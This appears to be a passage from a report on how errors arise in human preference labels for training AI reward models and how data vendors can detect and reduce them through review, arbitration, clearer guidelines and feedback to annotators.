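*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels with random ones, some of which are right by chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 72.2% with three-quarters random and 53.2% with all of them random. With three-quarters random, the reward model got 74% of the safety comparisons right, but only 55% of the hard chat comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. A rise in random errors may therefore show up first in subtle judgements.

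In two simulated robot-hand tasks, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the programmed reward in 55% and 60% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The raters may have been judging something other than what the reward measured.

### Looking for wrong labels in public datasets

Researchers have also looked for errors in public data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of dialogue comparisons, and used them to check its labels. On about 25% of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher. The team sorted the pairs by how strongly the average scores supported the label, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two tenths with the least-supported labels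 did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did little better than guessing. Reversing the labels in the two worst tenths made that data useful. In a separate validation set, GPT-4's judgments matched only 16% of the 500 least-supported labels, but 96% of the 500 best-supported. *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to choose which labels to reverse, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit summaries, and got better results from DPO on both.

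This method works for scattered mistakes, but it would add errors where the wrong answers are polished. All ten models would learn from the same labels to score polished answers higher. Their vote would wrongly flag the 40% of labels that were correct, and reversing those would leave every label favoring the wrong answer.

Estimates of noise rates have the same weakness. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which comes from Reddit. The figure for HH-RLHF is well above the 25% that the ten reward models disputed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model often disagreed with the labels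 in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which have low rates here. These percentages measure how often the labels conflict with some model's predictions, and a consistent bias in the labels would lower them.

### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

If a vendor knows the rate of random flips, ε, it can invert the formula to estimate the true preference from a recorded preference q as (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, this turns 0.68 back into 0.8. *Provably Robust DPO* builds this correction into training, but it requires the value of ε. The noise-tolerant method in the table above requires only an upper limit on the error rate. It gives little weight to suspected mistakes, which are pairs where the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. Its guarantee holds even if the error rate varies from pair to pair, as long as it is below one half on every pair.

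The polished wrong answers break that condition, and the correction then strengthens the error. It raises a recorded preference of 0.60 for the wrong answer to 0.67 if the developer assumes 20% random flips, and to 1 if the developer assumes 40%. At 1, the training treats every correct label as noise.

Correcting this kind of error takes outside information, because the noisy labels alone generally don't reveal how error rates vary across items (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CleanRM*). Their method uses a small set of clean labels, such as those from an expert audit, to estimate two rates for each answer: the chance that raters mark it bad if it is good, and the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. The correction works if the two rates add up to less than one. In principle, it can therefore handle polished answers even if raters approve 60% of the wrong ones, as long as they reject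 fewer than 40% of the right ones.

The team kept 5% of three public datasets clean and added errors to the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained the ordinary way predicted the clean ratings worse than guessing their average would (an R² of −0.19, where 1 is perfect). Correcting for one overall error rate raised R² to 0.10, and the full method raised it to 0.34. The team also trained Qwen3-8B with reward models built from PKU-SafeRLHF. On HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 with the ordinary reward model and 0.79 with the corrected one.

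For a vendor, the hard part is building the clean set. If auditors share the raters' preference for polish, the method will treat that preference as correct. The set must also contain enough polished wrong answers. If these make up 5% of the items, a clean sample of 50 will include two or three of them, and a sample of 5,000 will include about 250.

Deliberate poisoning of labels is even harder to handle. The guarantees in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) hold only for a simplified model and an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels.

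### Whether a large dataset averages errors out

With enough labels, independent errors that favour neither side largely cancel out, although the gap between scores stays smaller than it should be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if stressful work shifts many raters' judgements in the same direction, the shift survives averaging even when the raters work independently. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such a shift. Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming unlimited data, which removes all sampling error but leaves the reward biased.

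Errors that raters share also limit how much each extra label adds. If any two raters' errors on a question have a correlation of only 0.01, a million labels on that question are about as informative as 100 independent ones.

The best evidence for averaging comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as labels. The models became steadily better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic as the data grew. On questions with definite answers, mainly the larger models improved, and on matters of taste there was no clear trend. The votes came from StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites for specialists, where someone is likely to recognise a polished mistake. Models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum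 scored 84.4% on RewardBench with StackExchange votes, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, got the opposite result from a mixture of more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their initial reward model, while adding pairs that had passed their checks did. A model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. The two studies used different models and tests, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from the labels. But much public preference data was labelled by AI models, which are more likely to share errors than thousands of specialists voting separately.

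Liu and colleagues also compared ways for people to check the pairs. When checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had pair-specific guidance, search engines, AI assistants and other tools, the score rose to 74.2.

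## Choosing between second opinions, reviews and arbitration

A vendor that can afford a second person on every item has to decide what that person will do. That person can either answer the question without seeing the first answer or edit the first answer. When two people answer separately and disagree, a third can cast a deciding vote, or a more experienced *arbiter* can choose between the two versions. For long pieces of work, the vendor can also divide up the checking, so that some people find faults, others fix them, and others verify the fixes.

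### Short answers

Suppose each writer picks the better of two chatbot answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two writers will agree on the right answer for 64% of items, agree on the wrong one for 4% and disagree on 32%. If a third writer settles the disagreements and gets 20% of them wrong, 10.4% of all labels will be wrong. Asking all three writers about every item and taking the majority gives the same result, because a third vote changes nothing when the first two agree. Asking the third writer only when the first two disagree reduces the average number of opinions per item from 3 to 2.32.

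FromThePage, which runs a transcription platform, has published an archive's account of using this rule for historical records. If two people type the same thing, the entry goes into the database. If their versions differ, a third person types the record, and staff decide only when the third version matches neither of the first two.

The table compares the arrangements when each label is a choice between two answers. The assumptions are that a reviewer catches 60% of errors, changes 2% of correct labels to wrong ones and takes half as long as a writer, and that an arbiter settles 85% of disagreements correctly and takes as long as a writer.

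| Arrangement | Cost, in writers' time | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | 1 | 20.0% |
| One writer, then a reviewer | 1.5 | 9.6% |
| Two writers, and a third if they disagree | 2.32 | 10.4% |
| Two writers, and an arbiter if they disagree | 2.32 | 8.8% |
| Three writers on every item | 3 | 10.4% |

Much of the apparent saving from review here comes from the assumption about time. To check a preference label properly, a reviewer has to read both answers, which is most of the work of choosing between them. A second opinion then takes little more work than a review, and it also shows how often two people disagree, which can't be seen if a reviewer just edits the first label.

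The arbiter's 85% may also be too high, since disputed items are harder than average. In some disputes, neither side is wrong. Crowdworkers in Safe RLHF agreed on only 69% of helpfulness judgements, so an arbiter would have to settle nearly a third of such labels, and the training data would reflect the arbiter's taste on those items.

Duplication catches more errors when the answer is a name, a date or a number than when it is a choice between A and B. If two people independently misread 20% of the names in a document, and every name has ten equally likely misreadings, they will agree on the same wrong name only 0.4% of the time. With the same error rate on a choice between two options, they would agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time. The arbiter gets a few more disputes over names, but far fewer errors go unnoticed. This advantage disappears when both people make the same mistake for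 the same reason.

Vendors that already collect many votes per item can often buy fewer. *Minority Reports* (2025) examined more than 210,000 image-labelling tasks from a professional annotation platform and found that a policy of pruning redundant votes cut costs by 35% while keeping over 99.9% of the majority-vote labels. The majority can itself be wrong, so the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how accurate the labels were.

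### Long answers

Two people who each write a page will almost never produce the same text, so software cannot check whether they agree. FromThePage notes that projects mainly use independent duplicates for short, structured records such as census entries and ships' logs.

Zooniverse, a site where volunteers help with research, had several volunteers transcribe the same whole letters. *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, by Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, describes errors that arose when software combined the transcriptions. The software lined up the versions of each line word by word and kept the most common word in each position. In one line, three volunteers had typed "cannot think" and a fourth had typed "can not think". The software gave the fourth volunteer's "not" its own position and produced "I cannot not think", which reverses the meaning and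 which nobody had written. The team had chosen to keep such stray words because dropping them often removed words that belonged in the text. On another page, the software merged a whole block of small print into one meaningless sentence.

A vote between complete versions avoids this problem, but it discards everything good in the losing versions. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) proposed *Find-Fix-Verify* in *Soylent*, which uses votes on small parts of a long text. Soylent was an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers marked passages that could be cut down, and the software kept those marked by at least two workers. Five other workers rewrote each passage but could not change the rest of the paragraph. Five more then voted out rewrites that contained mistakes or changed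 the meaning. Nobody could vote on a passage they had rewritten.

Finding and fixing errors are separate tasks because a worker who does both tends to fix the easiest error and stop. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, changed a single character. A worker assigned a particular passage to fix can't choose an easier one. The separation also restrains overeager workers, such as one who had replaced the word "dominant" with a string of ten alternatives.

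The voters did only moderately well at rejecting bad rewrites. Of 126 suggestions, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters rejected 19 of these, along with 15 of the 89 good ones, which reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to 20%. They did better in a proofreading test, where they chose the best correction instead of rejecting bad ones. Although 45% of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical, the winning corrections fixed 29 of the 33 errors that earlier workers had found. The comparison is loose because the texts and tasks differed, but it favours asking checkers to choose among several versions where a vendor can afford them.

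The proofreading texts contained 49 errors, of which 20 survived. Nobody had marked 16 of these. The other four shared a passage with a more obvious error, which the workers fixed instead. Having more people look for errors might have helped with the 16 unmarked ones, but adding voters could not have.

Shortening a paragraph cost an average of $1.41: 55 cents for finding passages, 48 for rewriting them and 38 for voting. Proofreading cost $3.40 because the paragraphs needed more work. Dividing the work also led to conflicting edits. In one technical paragraph, two workers shortened neighbouring passages, and one cut a parenthesis while the other cut the main phrase. Conflicting edits could easily damage an example answer in which each step of reasoning follows from the last. Dividing the work suits grading lists better, since each requirement can be judged separately and the hardest errors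 to notice are missing requirements, which need several people to look for them.

In some recent projects, reviewers find the errors and the original writer fixes them. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), a project to correct machine-read documents, an inspector tags errors and the writer repairs them. The inspector then rechecks only the tagged places, so errors the inspector didn't tag get no further check at that stage. *VeriWeb* (2025), whose research tasks take one or two hours each, had two teams review every piece of work separately. The original writer revised it in response to both, and a separate person verified the result. The writer's work cost $50 and the review teams' bonuses came to $20, an expense that makes sense for a test set but hardly for preference labels. Neither project reports how well a cheaper arrangement would have worked.

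### Seeing earlier work

Having people edit in turn suits long answers because each person can keep what is good and add to it. It also exposes each person to earlier editors' mistakes. Little, Chilton and colleagues measured both effects on Mechanical Turk in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010) by having some workers build on earlier attempts and others work alone.

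In one experiment, six workers described each of 30 photographs, either separately or by improving one another's descriptions in turn. The improved descriptions scored 7.9 out of 10, and the best of the six separate descriptions scored 7.4. The improved descriptions were longer (336 characters against 241), which accounted for the whole difference. Workers spent about the same time either way, but those who started from an existing description could use that time to add detail.

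When workers invented company names instead, those who saw earlier suggestions produced better names on average, but workers on their own came up with the top-rated name for four of the six companies. People who saw a list of names made variations on it. The two results suggest that writers should improve an example answer in turn if it must be complete, but that a vendor that wants one excellent answer may do better to commission several and pick the best.

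When workers tried to read twelve heavily blurred passages, those who saw earlier guesses got 65% of words right and those who worked alone got 62%, a difference well within chance. But on one passage, earlier mistakes badly misled later workers. It began "Please do not touch anything in this house", which early guesses had turned into "Please do ask about anything you need". Later workers fitted the remaining words around this plausible sentence, and after sixteen workers the text was only 30% correct. Several people who saw only the blurred text read the passage almost perfectly.

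In 2018, Blickhan and colleagues ran the same letters through two versions of the Zooniverse site and had better results with shared work. About 1,600 volunteers transcribed alone, and about 1,500 could see, accept or edit earlier transcriptions. The team compared both sets of transcriptions with an expert's transcription of 19 pages. The shared transcriptions were closer to the expert's on 14 pages and further away on four. The volunteers who shared their work also finished the whole collection before the others were halfway through.

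Part of that speed came from the rules. A line counted as complete when an average of three people agreed on each word, and volunteers who opened an earlier transcription submitted it unchanged about 80% of the time. Three matching entries could therefore mean that one person read the handwriting and two accepted the result. The shared version's higher accuracy is harder to dismiss, although the 19 pages came from only five letters and the merging software caused some of the errors in the separate version. The shared version was still more accurate after the three pages with the largest differences were removed. Volunteers working alone also tended to skip the hardest passages, which left too few transcriptions of those passages to compare.

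A more recent experiment also favours working in turn, but only for coverage. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had eight people describe images, with each later person adding only what earlier ones had missed. This method produced 36.7 details per image, compared with 33.6 from separate descriptions, and was faster. However, it also has people speak instead of type, which alone more than doubled the rate at which they produced details. The team counted details, not mistakes, so the results don't show whether later speakers repeated earlier errors.

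### Arbitration and review at FamilySearch

The most direct comparison of arbitration with review comes from genealogy. FamilySearch has volunteers type up names, dates and places from images of old records. In its established method, two volunteers transcribed each record separately and an arbiter settled their differences. *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) tested this against peer review, in which a second volunteer checked and corrected the first one's entries. The study used 2,000 census images and compared the results with a truth set of transcriptions treated as correct.

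Arbitration had a slightly lower error rate than review. Reviewers missed more of the first volunteer's errors than arbitration did, but they also introduced fewer new ones. This trade-off is expected when a checker can see the earlier answer, and Cymek's inspectors showed the same pattern with false alarms. Reviewing a record took about half as long as transcribing it from scratch. A transcription and a review together therefore take about as long as 1.5 transcriptions, whereas arbitration takes two transcriptions plus the arbiter's time. With review, the same volunteers could cover at least a third more records, with a small loss of accuracy.

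The researchers also tried adding an arbiter to rule on the reviewer's changes. This did not improve the results and made some slightly worse, because the arbiters sided too often with the first transcriber.

Adjudicators elsewhere also tend to leave the first answer in place. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that do software work through a graphical interface, two people annotated the same 32 agent runs. Adjudication covered 110 entries on which they differed and changed the original annotator's answer in 17. The original annotator may have been right in most of the other 93. Only a truth set, such as the one FamilySearch had, can show whether deferring to the first answer does harm.

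Arbiters can also become a bottleneck. In *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* (2013), FamilySearch appealed for help with nearly four million images waiting for arbitration. Volunteers needed to have transcribed at least 2,000 records to qualify as arbiters. FamilySearch seems to have changed its method since then, though the evidence here is one volunteer's account. In the forum thread *where do i find accuracy of indexing projects* (2021), Melissa Himes called double transcription with arbitration "the old system".

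A vendor should apply the experiment's conclusions with some care. A census entry has one right answer, and a reviewer can quickly compare it with the image, but checking a medical claim in an example answer may take longer than writing the claim did. The transcribers were also volunteers, who gain nothing by approving records they have not read, whereas a contractor paid a fixed rate per item earns more per hour that way.

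### Choosing what to review at Argonaut

FamilySearch compared ways of checking every record. In *Argonaut*, Haas, Ansel and colleagues (2015) could not afford to check everything, so they looked for the best way to spend the money they had. Two internet companies, Locu and GoDaddy, used the Argonaut system to organise contractors who turned restaurant menus and other price lists into structured data. Software made the first attempt at each task and a contractor corrected it, which could take anything from a few moments to three hours. Over almost three years, the contractors worked more than half a million hours and completed 1.3 million tasks.

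About 300 people worked in the system at a time. About 78% were writers, known as data entry specialists, 12% were reviewers, and 10% were senior reviewers, who mostly checked other reviewers. A manager promoted from the best reviewers answered questions, wrote training material and emailed people about their recurring mistakes. New writers studied a guide for several days and took a quiz. Reviewers then checked all of the new writers' tasks for four weeks.

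The company paid writers a fixed rate per task, set by difficulty once a reviewer had confirmed that the work was correct. Reviewers earned an hourly wage, higher than a typical writer's earnings, so that they could take time over their comments. The manager earned the most. The company ranked everyone by speed and by the quality of their poorer tasks, and used the ranking to decide promotions and ration hours. The top 10% could work 45 hours a week, the next 25% could work 35, and those at the bottom could work only 10.

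The budget allowed an average of 1.56 people per task, meaning one writer and 0.56 reviews. Each task could receive up to two reviews. Spreading the reviews evenly would have wasted many of them, because in 62% of tasks reviewers changed less than 2.5% of the lines. Haas and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model, the TaskGrader, to predict how much of a task a reviewer would change. The model used signs such as spelling mistakes, implausible prices, the time the writer had taken and the writer's record. Every few hours, the software reset the score above which a task went to review, so that the number of reviews matched the budget.

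Facts about the task predicted errors better than facts about the writer. In a blog post, Adam Marcus, one of the system's designers, attributed this to long working relationships. Half the contractors had stayed for more than two and a half years, and by then the difficulty of a task mattered more than who did it. A vendor with high turnover may well find the reverse.

The team could not train the TaskGrader on tasks the model had selected for review. Those tasks all looked bad in advance, so it would never have learned about errors in tasks that looked fine. Instead, the team set aside part of the review budget for randomly chosen tasks and trained future versions only on those. For example, if reviewers could see 30% of tasks, the TaskGrader would choose 25% and the team would pick the other 5% at random.

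With 20 reviews for every 100 tasks, the best use of the TaskGrader caught 118% more errors than random spot checks. The advantage fell to 54% with 40 reviews, 35% with 60, 21% with 80 and 16% with 100. The company's own budget was 56 reviews per 100 tasks, and Marcus puts the practical benefit at around 50%. Many projects can review less than that. The multilingual project in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), which marked personal information in text, reviewed only 10–15% of its production work because review was slow and expensive.

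An "error caught" in these figures is a line that a reviewer changed, whether or not the change was right. At one stage, reviewers were tidying the wording of writers' comments, which had no effect on the price lists, and the system counted each edit as an error. To find out whether review helped, two of the researchers compared the before and after versions of 71 tasks without knowing which was which. They judged that review had improved 51 (71.8%), made 7 worse (9.9%) and made no clear difference to 13. The sample included only tasks in which the reviewer had changed more than 5% of the lines, so it gives no information about lighter edits or errors that reviewers missed.

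### When a second review is worth buying

The two studies appear to conflict on whether adding another tier helps. FamilySearch gained nothing from another arbiter, while Argonaut caught more errors when it sent some tasks for a second review.

The extra people had different jobs. An arbiter who rules on a reviewer's changes can only keep or undo them, and never looks for errors that both the writer and the reviewer missed. Argonaut's senior reviewers examined the whole task again and could correct anything they found. In the running example, the reviewer corrects 120 errors in a batch and spoils 16 good items. An arbiter who undoes all 16 bad changes still leaves the batch worse than the reviewer did if they also undo more than 16 of the 120 corrections, or about 13%. Even a mild preference for the first writer can cause this. The real reviews at Argonaut had a similar balance, with 51 tasks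 improved and 7 made worse.

Argonaut also chose which tasks to review twice. Second reviews of randomly chosen tasks caught fewer errors than first reviews of new ones. When the TaskGrader chose the tasks, the best share of reviewed tasks to review twice was about 14% at most budgets and 29% when the budget allowed one review per task. At that budget, random checking reviews every task once, so choosing which tasks to review has no advantage by itself. The 16% gain came entirely from skipping the roughly 22% of tasks that looked cleanest and giving second reviews to a similar number that looked worst.

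The remaining difference is in how the two measured errors. FamilySearch had a truth set, so a tier that did harm showed up as a higher error rate. Argonaut counted changes, which can't show whether a tier did harm. If an arbiter had reversed a hundred good corrections, Argonaut would have counted a hundred more errors caught. Its blind comparison checked whether changes were improvements only for first reviews. The two reviews also tended to change different tasks. About a quarter of the fifth of tasks that changed most in the first review were also among the fifth that changed most in the second, compared with the fifth expected by chance. Haas and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may be better at hard errors, or that the first reviewers' attention may have lapsed, but the same pattern would appear if senior reviewers had different tastes.

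The evidence therefore supports a second full review of selected long tasks, though less strongly than it appears to from the headline figures. It gives little support for having an arbiter rule on a reviewer's corrections.

Newer research has not settled the matter. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 47 papers on annotation quality reported the stage at which checks took place. The team, from the data vendor Centific, knew of no experiment that had run the same check at different stages. In their model, the order of the checks does not affect the final error rate as long as each check's catch rate stays the same. An early check can still save money by catching errors before anyone spends time on the next stage.

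That model leaves out the errors reviewers introduce, which make the order of review matter. Suppose a bold reviewer catches 80% of errors and introduces errors into 5% of good items, while a cautious one catches 50% and introduces errors into 1%. If 20% of items are wrong at the start, 4.9% will be wrong after both reviews when the bold reviewer goes first, and 6.6% when the cautious one does. Nobody checks the mistakes the last reviewer introduces, so the reviewer who introduces the fewest should go last.

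### Spending a fixed budget

A vendor can treat the whole question as one of buying corrections at the lowest price. Reviewing one item removes, on average, ed − (1 − e)f errors, where e is the chance that the item is wrong, d the catch rate and f the introduced-error rate. Dividing this by the time a review takes gives the errors removed per hour. The procedure is then:

1. Estimate e for each kind of item from a blind check of a random sample, and d and f by comparing that check with what reviewers did to the same items.
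2. Choose the form of the check. Use separate opinions when software can compare the answers and a fresh answer takes about as long as a review. Use a reviewer when checking is much quicker than writing. For work made of many separable parts, such as a grading list, have several people look for faults before anyone fixes them.
3. Rank every possible check by the errors it removes per hour, and give more weight to errors that would do more harm. Include second reviews in the same ranking, using the error rate that remains after the first review and the share of those remaining errors that another reviewer would catch.
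4. Buy checks from the top of the ranking until the money runs out, and never buy one that adds more errors than it removes.
5. Keep part of the budget for items chosen at random, and use the results to update the estimates.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 items contains 200 medical questions, half of them answered wrongly, and 800 everyday questions, 12.5% of them answered wrongly. As before, 200 items are wrong in all. The vendor can afford 400 reviews of equal length, with a catch rate of 60% and an introduced-error rate of 2%. Choosing the items to review at random would leave 15.8% of the batch wrong.

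A first review removes 0.29 errors on average from a medical item and 0.06 from an everyday item, so the vendor should review the medical items first. This takes 200 reviews and leaves 21% of the medical items wrong. If the next reviewer also catches 60% of the remaining errors, a second review of a medical item removes 0.11 errors, which is still more than a first review of an everyday item. Spending the other 200 reviews this way leaves 12.0% of the batch wrong. But if the second reviewer has the same blind spots and catches only 29%, as in the earlier example of easy and hard errors, a second review removes only 0.045 errors. The vendor should then spend the other 200 reviews on everyday items, which leaves 13.1% of the batch wrong. The vendor can find out which case applies by planting items with known errors, called seeded items.

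The same reasoning helps set the review budget. If 20% of items are wrong, a vendor that could identify them perfectly would need to review only that 20%, but real selection is less exact. *ACT as Human* (2025) had an AI model label data and then criticise its own labels to decide which ones people should check. With a review budget equal to the error rate, some wrong labels escaped review, and models trained on the data did slightly worse than they would have on fully corrected labels. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap on four of the six datasets and narrowed it considerably on the other two.

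## Writing the instructions and sending corrections back to writers

A reviewer who changes a correct label to a wrong one adds one error to the batch. If the reviewer also gives the writer a wrong explanation for the change, the writer may repeat the error on every similar item. A writer who does this on 40 items a week adds 40 errors a week, and if the vendor reviews only a sample, reviewers will never see most of them.

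Suppose an AI company's guidelines tell writers to mark answers down for "unnecessary warnings". The company means the stock advice to see a doctor that chatbots add to answers about vitamins. The vendor's reviewers think the phrase means any warning the user did not ask for. In a batch of 1,000 medical comparisons, there are 400 where the right choice depends on a warning that the user needs and only one answer gives, as in the ibuprofen item. Everyone judges the other 600 correctly.

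At first, writers choose the answer without the warning in 100 of the 400 pairs. Reviewers return the other 300 with comments, and writers learn to treat warnings as padding. Some months later, they choose the answer without the warning in 350 of 400 such pairs.

| | At first | After months of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' labels that match the reviewers' | 70% | 95% |
| Writers' labels that are right | 90% | 65% |
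| Labels right after reviewers correct a random 30% | 81% | 63.5% |
| Labels right after reviewers correct everything | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy falls by one point for every point that agreement rises. If reviewers check everything, the feedback doesn't change the delivered labels, but it removes most of the evidence that something is wrong. Disputes about one phrase fall from 300 in the first batch to 50 in the later one.

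Promotion can then keep the misreading in place. A writer who understands the rule as the company intended matches the reviewers on 600 of the 1,000 items, while one who shares their misreading matches them on all 1,000. If the vendor promotes the writers with the highest agreement, the next reviewers will all share the misreading.

Agreement between writers can give an early warning because it falls before it rises. If writers choose independently on each of the 400 pairs, two writers will agree on 85% of the batch at first, 80% when opinion is evenly split, and 91% at the end. If a vendor's writers disagree more after training, the training may be at fault.

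### Whether writers learn from returned work

An experiment with the Shepherd feedback system suggests that writers move towards their reviewers' standard. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1.50 to review six products they owned. One group received no feedback. A second group checked each of their own reviews against a list of ten features of a good review. For a third group, an expert assessed each review against the same list while the worker wrote the next one, and the worker read the assessment before starting the one after that.

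The expert, who didn't know which group had written what, gave scores out of 9. The averages were 5.7 without feedback, 6.0 with expert feedback and 6.4 with self-checking. The gap between the two kinds of feedback could be due to chance. Expert feedback led to far more revision (56.5% against 24.8%), and revised versions scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals.

Some of the benefit may have come from weaker writers leaving. The dropout rate was 78% with self-checking, 61% with expert feedback and 47% without feedback. The self-checking results come from 20 people. Other Mechanical Turk workers who rated the reviews saw no clear difference between the groups. The expert also scored the work with the same list used to teach the writers, so a mistaken list might have raised the scores too. Dow and colleagues left the effect of bad feedback to later research.

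Self-checking is still worth trying because it takes no reviewer's time. Writers also hear directly from the person who wrote the rule, not through a reviewer's paraphrase.

### Why writers give way

A writer who thinks the reviewer is wrong often has good reasons to comply. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, an interview study of image-labelling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia, found that managers and staff defined quality as doing what the client expects. Annotators took their doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, the quality team and finally the client. One reviewer in Buenos Aires concluded "I had been wrong all along" after the client rejected an interpretation the reviewer had been certain of.

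Clients know best what their product is for, and several annotators told the researchers that clear instructions made the work easier. But a client's authority doesn't settle questions of fact. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) also describes a project in which annotators in Sofia sorted photographs of faces by age, with one category for people over 65. When asked how anyone could tell, the annotator managing the project zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes and said everything was clear. Nobody on the team had raised a question about the project, and a manager could easily mistake that for a sign of good instructions.

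*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws partly on the same fieldwork in Buenos Aires and adds interviews with Venezuelan platform workers and an analysis of 210 instruction documents. The platform workers had no way to send feedback to clients. Some instructions included threats to ban workers and withhold their pay for low-quality answers, and quality meant matching the client's answer. One worker said that clients would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latin American would read it differently. At the Buenos Aires firm, workers could raise concerns with managers, but these rarely reached the client. Neither study measured how many labels were wrong.

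Raters in the United States describe similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. One of them said that when two raters' scores differ, they hold a consensus meeting, where the "more domineering" rater bullies the other into changing their answers. The same worker said that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said she received less than a week of training, was told to put quality before speed, and was reprimanded days later for being slow. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

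If that account of the meetings is right, the meetings waste the second rater's opinion. When the more forceful rater always wins but is right no more often than the other, the final labels are only as accurate as a single rater's. The vendor's records will show complete agreement unless the vendor keeps the scores from before the meeting.

Inadequate training adds to the pressure, because writers who don't understand a rule have to infer it from the work that comes back. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The study also lists unclear evaluation measures as one way workers lack control over their work. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes workers who suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants because they fear losing pay.

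Some projects also select people by how well they match the majority. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight workers labelled each Reddit post. The researchers removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, then made a list of approved workers who matched it at least 50% of the time. These low thresholds were meant to catch people who had not read the posts. A writer who understood the warnings rule and matched everyone else on 60% of items would pass both thresholds but fail one set at 70%.

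*SLVMEval* (2026), a test of methods for evaluating AI-generated videos, looked for workers who repeatedly disagreed on items where nearly everyone else agreed. It also looked for other signs, such as very fast work, and flagged workers were reviewed by hand. This is fairer to people who differ on hard items. But if nearly all writers share a misreading, the 400 affected items look easy and a writer who gets them right looks careless, so the manual review has to catch the mistake.

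Peer judgement can still be useful when peers know the right answer. In *Crowd Guilds*, a two-week experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers, peer ratings predicted workers' accuracy on tasks with known answers better than their acceptance rates did.

### Finding unclear rules before production

Annotators can find many of the gaps in a rule before it causes labelling errors. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, tested a three-stage method on questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers first searched the web for images where the answer was unclear and gave each a short description, such as "toy dog". The researchers, acting as the client, decided how to label some of these cases and added them to the instructions. Other workers then labelled a set of test images.

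In one version, the client wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, but the question didn't mention them. Nine people worked under each set of instructions:

| Added to the question | All images correct | Wolves, foxes and similar animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1% | 37.0% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 66.4% | 14.8% |
| Pictures of ambiguous cases | 89.5% | 44.4% |
| Descriptions of ambiguous cases | 91.0% | 74.1% |
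| Pictures and descriptions | 87.0% | 48.1% |

Workers shown random examples labeled 98.6% of the clear images correctly but only 41.7% of the ambiguous ones. The majority of nine votes was usually wrong on the ambiguous images, so paying for more votes would not have helped. Descriptions beat random examples on all six versions of the task, by between 1 and 25 percentage points. They probably did better than pictures because a description covers a whole class of cases. Workers also applied the decisions to cases they hadn't seen, correctly excluding stuffed toys after learning that robot dogs did not count.

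The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose some unintuitive rules and included many hard images. The experiment also measured accuracy against the client's decisions. Workers would presumably learn a bad decision about warnings just as readily as a good one, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide the medical cases.

The search needed few workers. Fifteen who could see earlier finds submitted valid ambiguous cases 93% of the time, compared with 60% for fifteen who could not. The first group found five useful kinds of ambiguity and the second found four. In an earlier pilot, one worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua described as a "toy dog", which puzzled the researchers until they learned that the phrase also means a small breed. They then added the question "Is there a toy dog in this image?" to the experiment and tested it with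 each meaning.

### When informed people differ

Clearer instructions cannot remove every disagreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five sources of trouble that can all look like a wrong label. Applied to medical comparisons, they might look like this:

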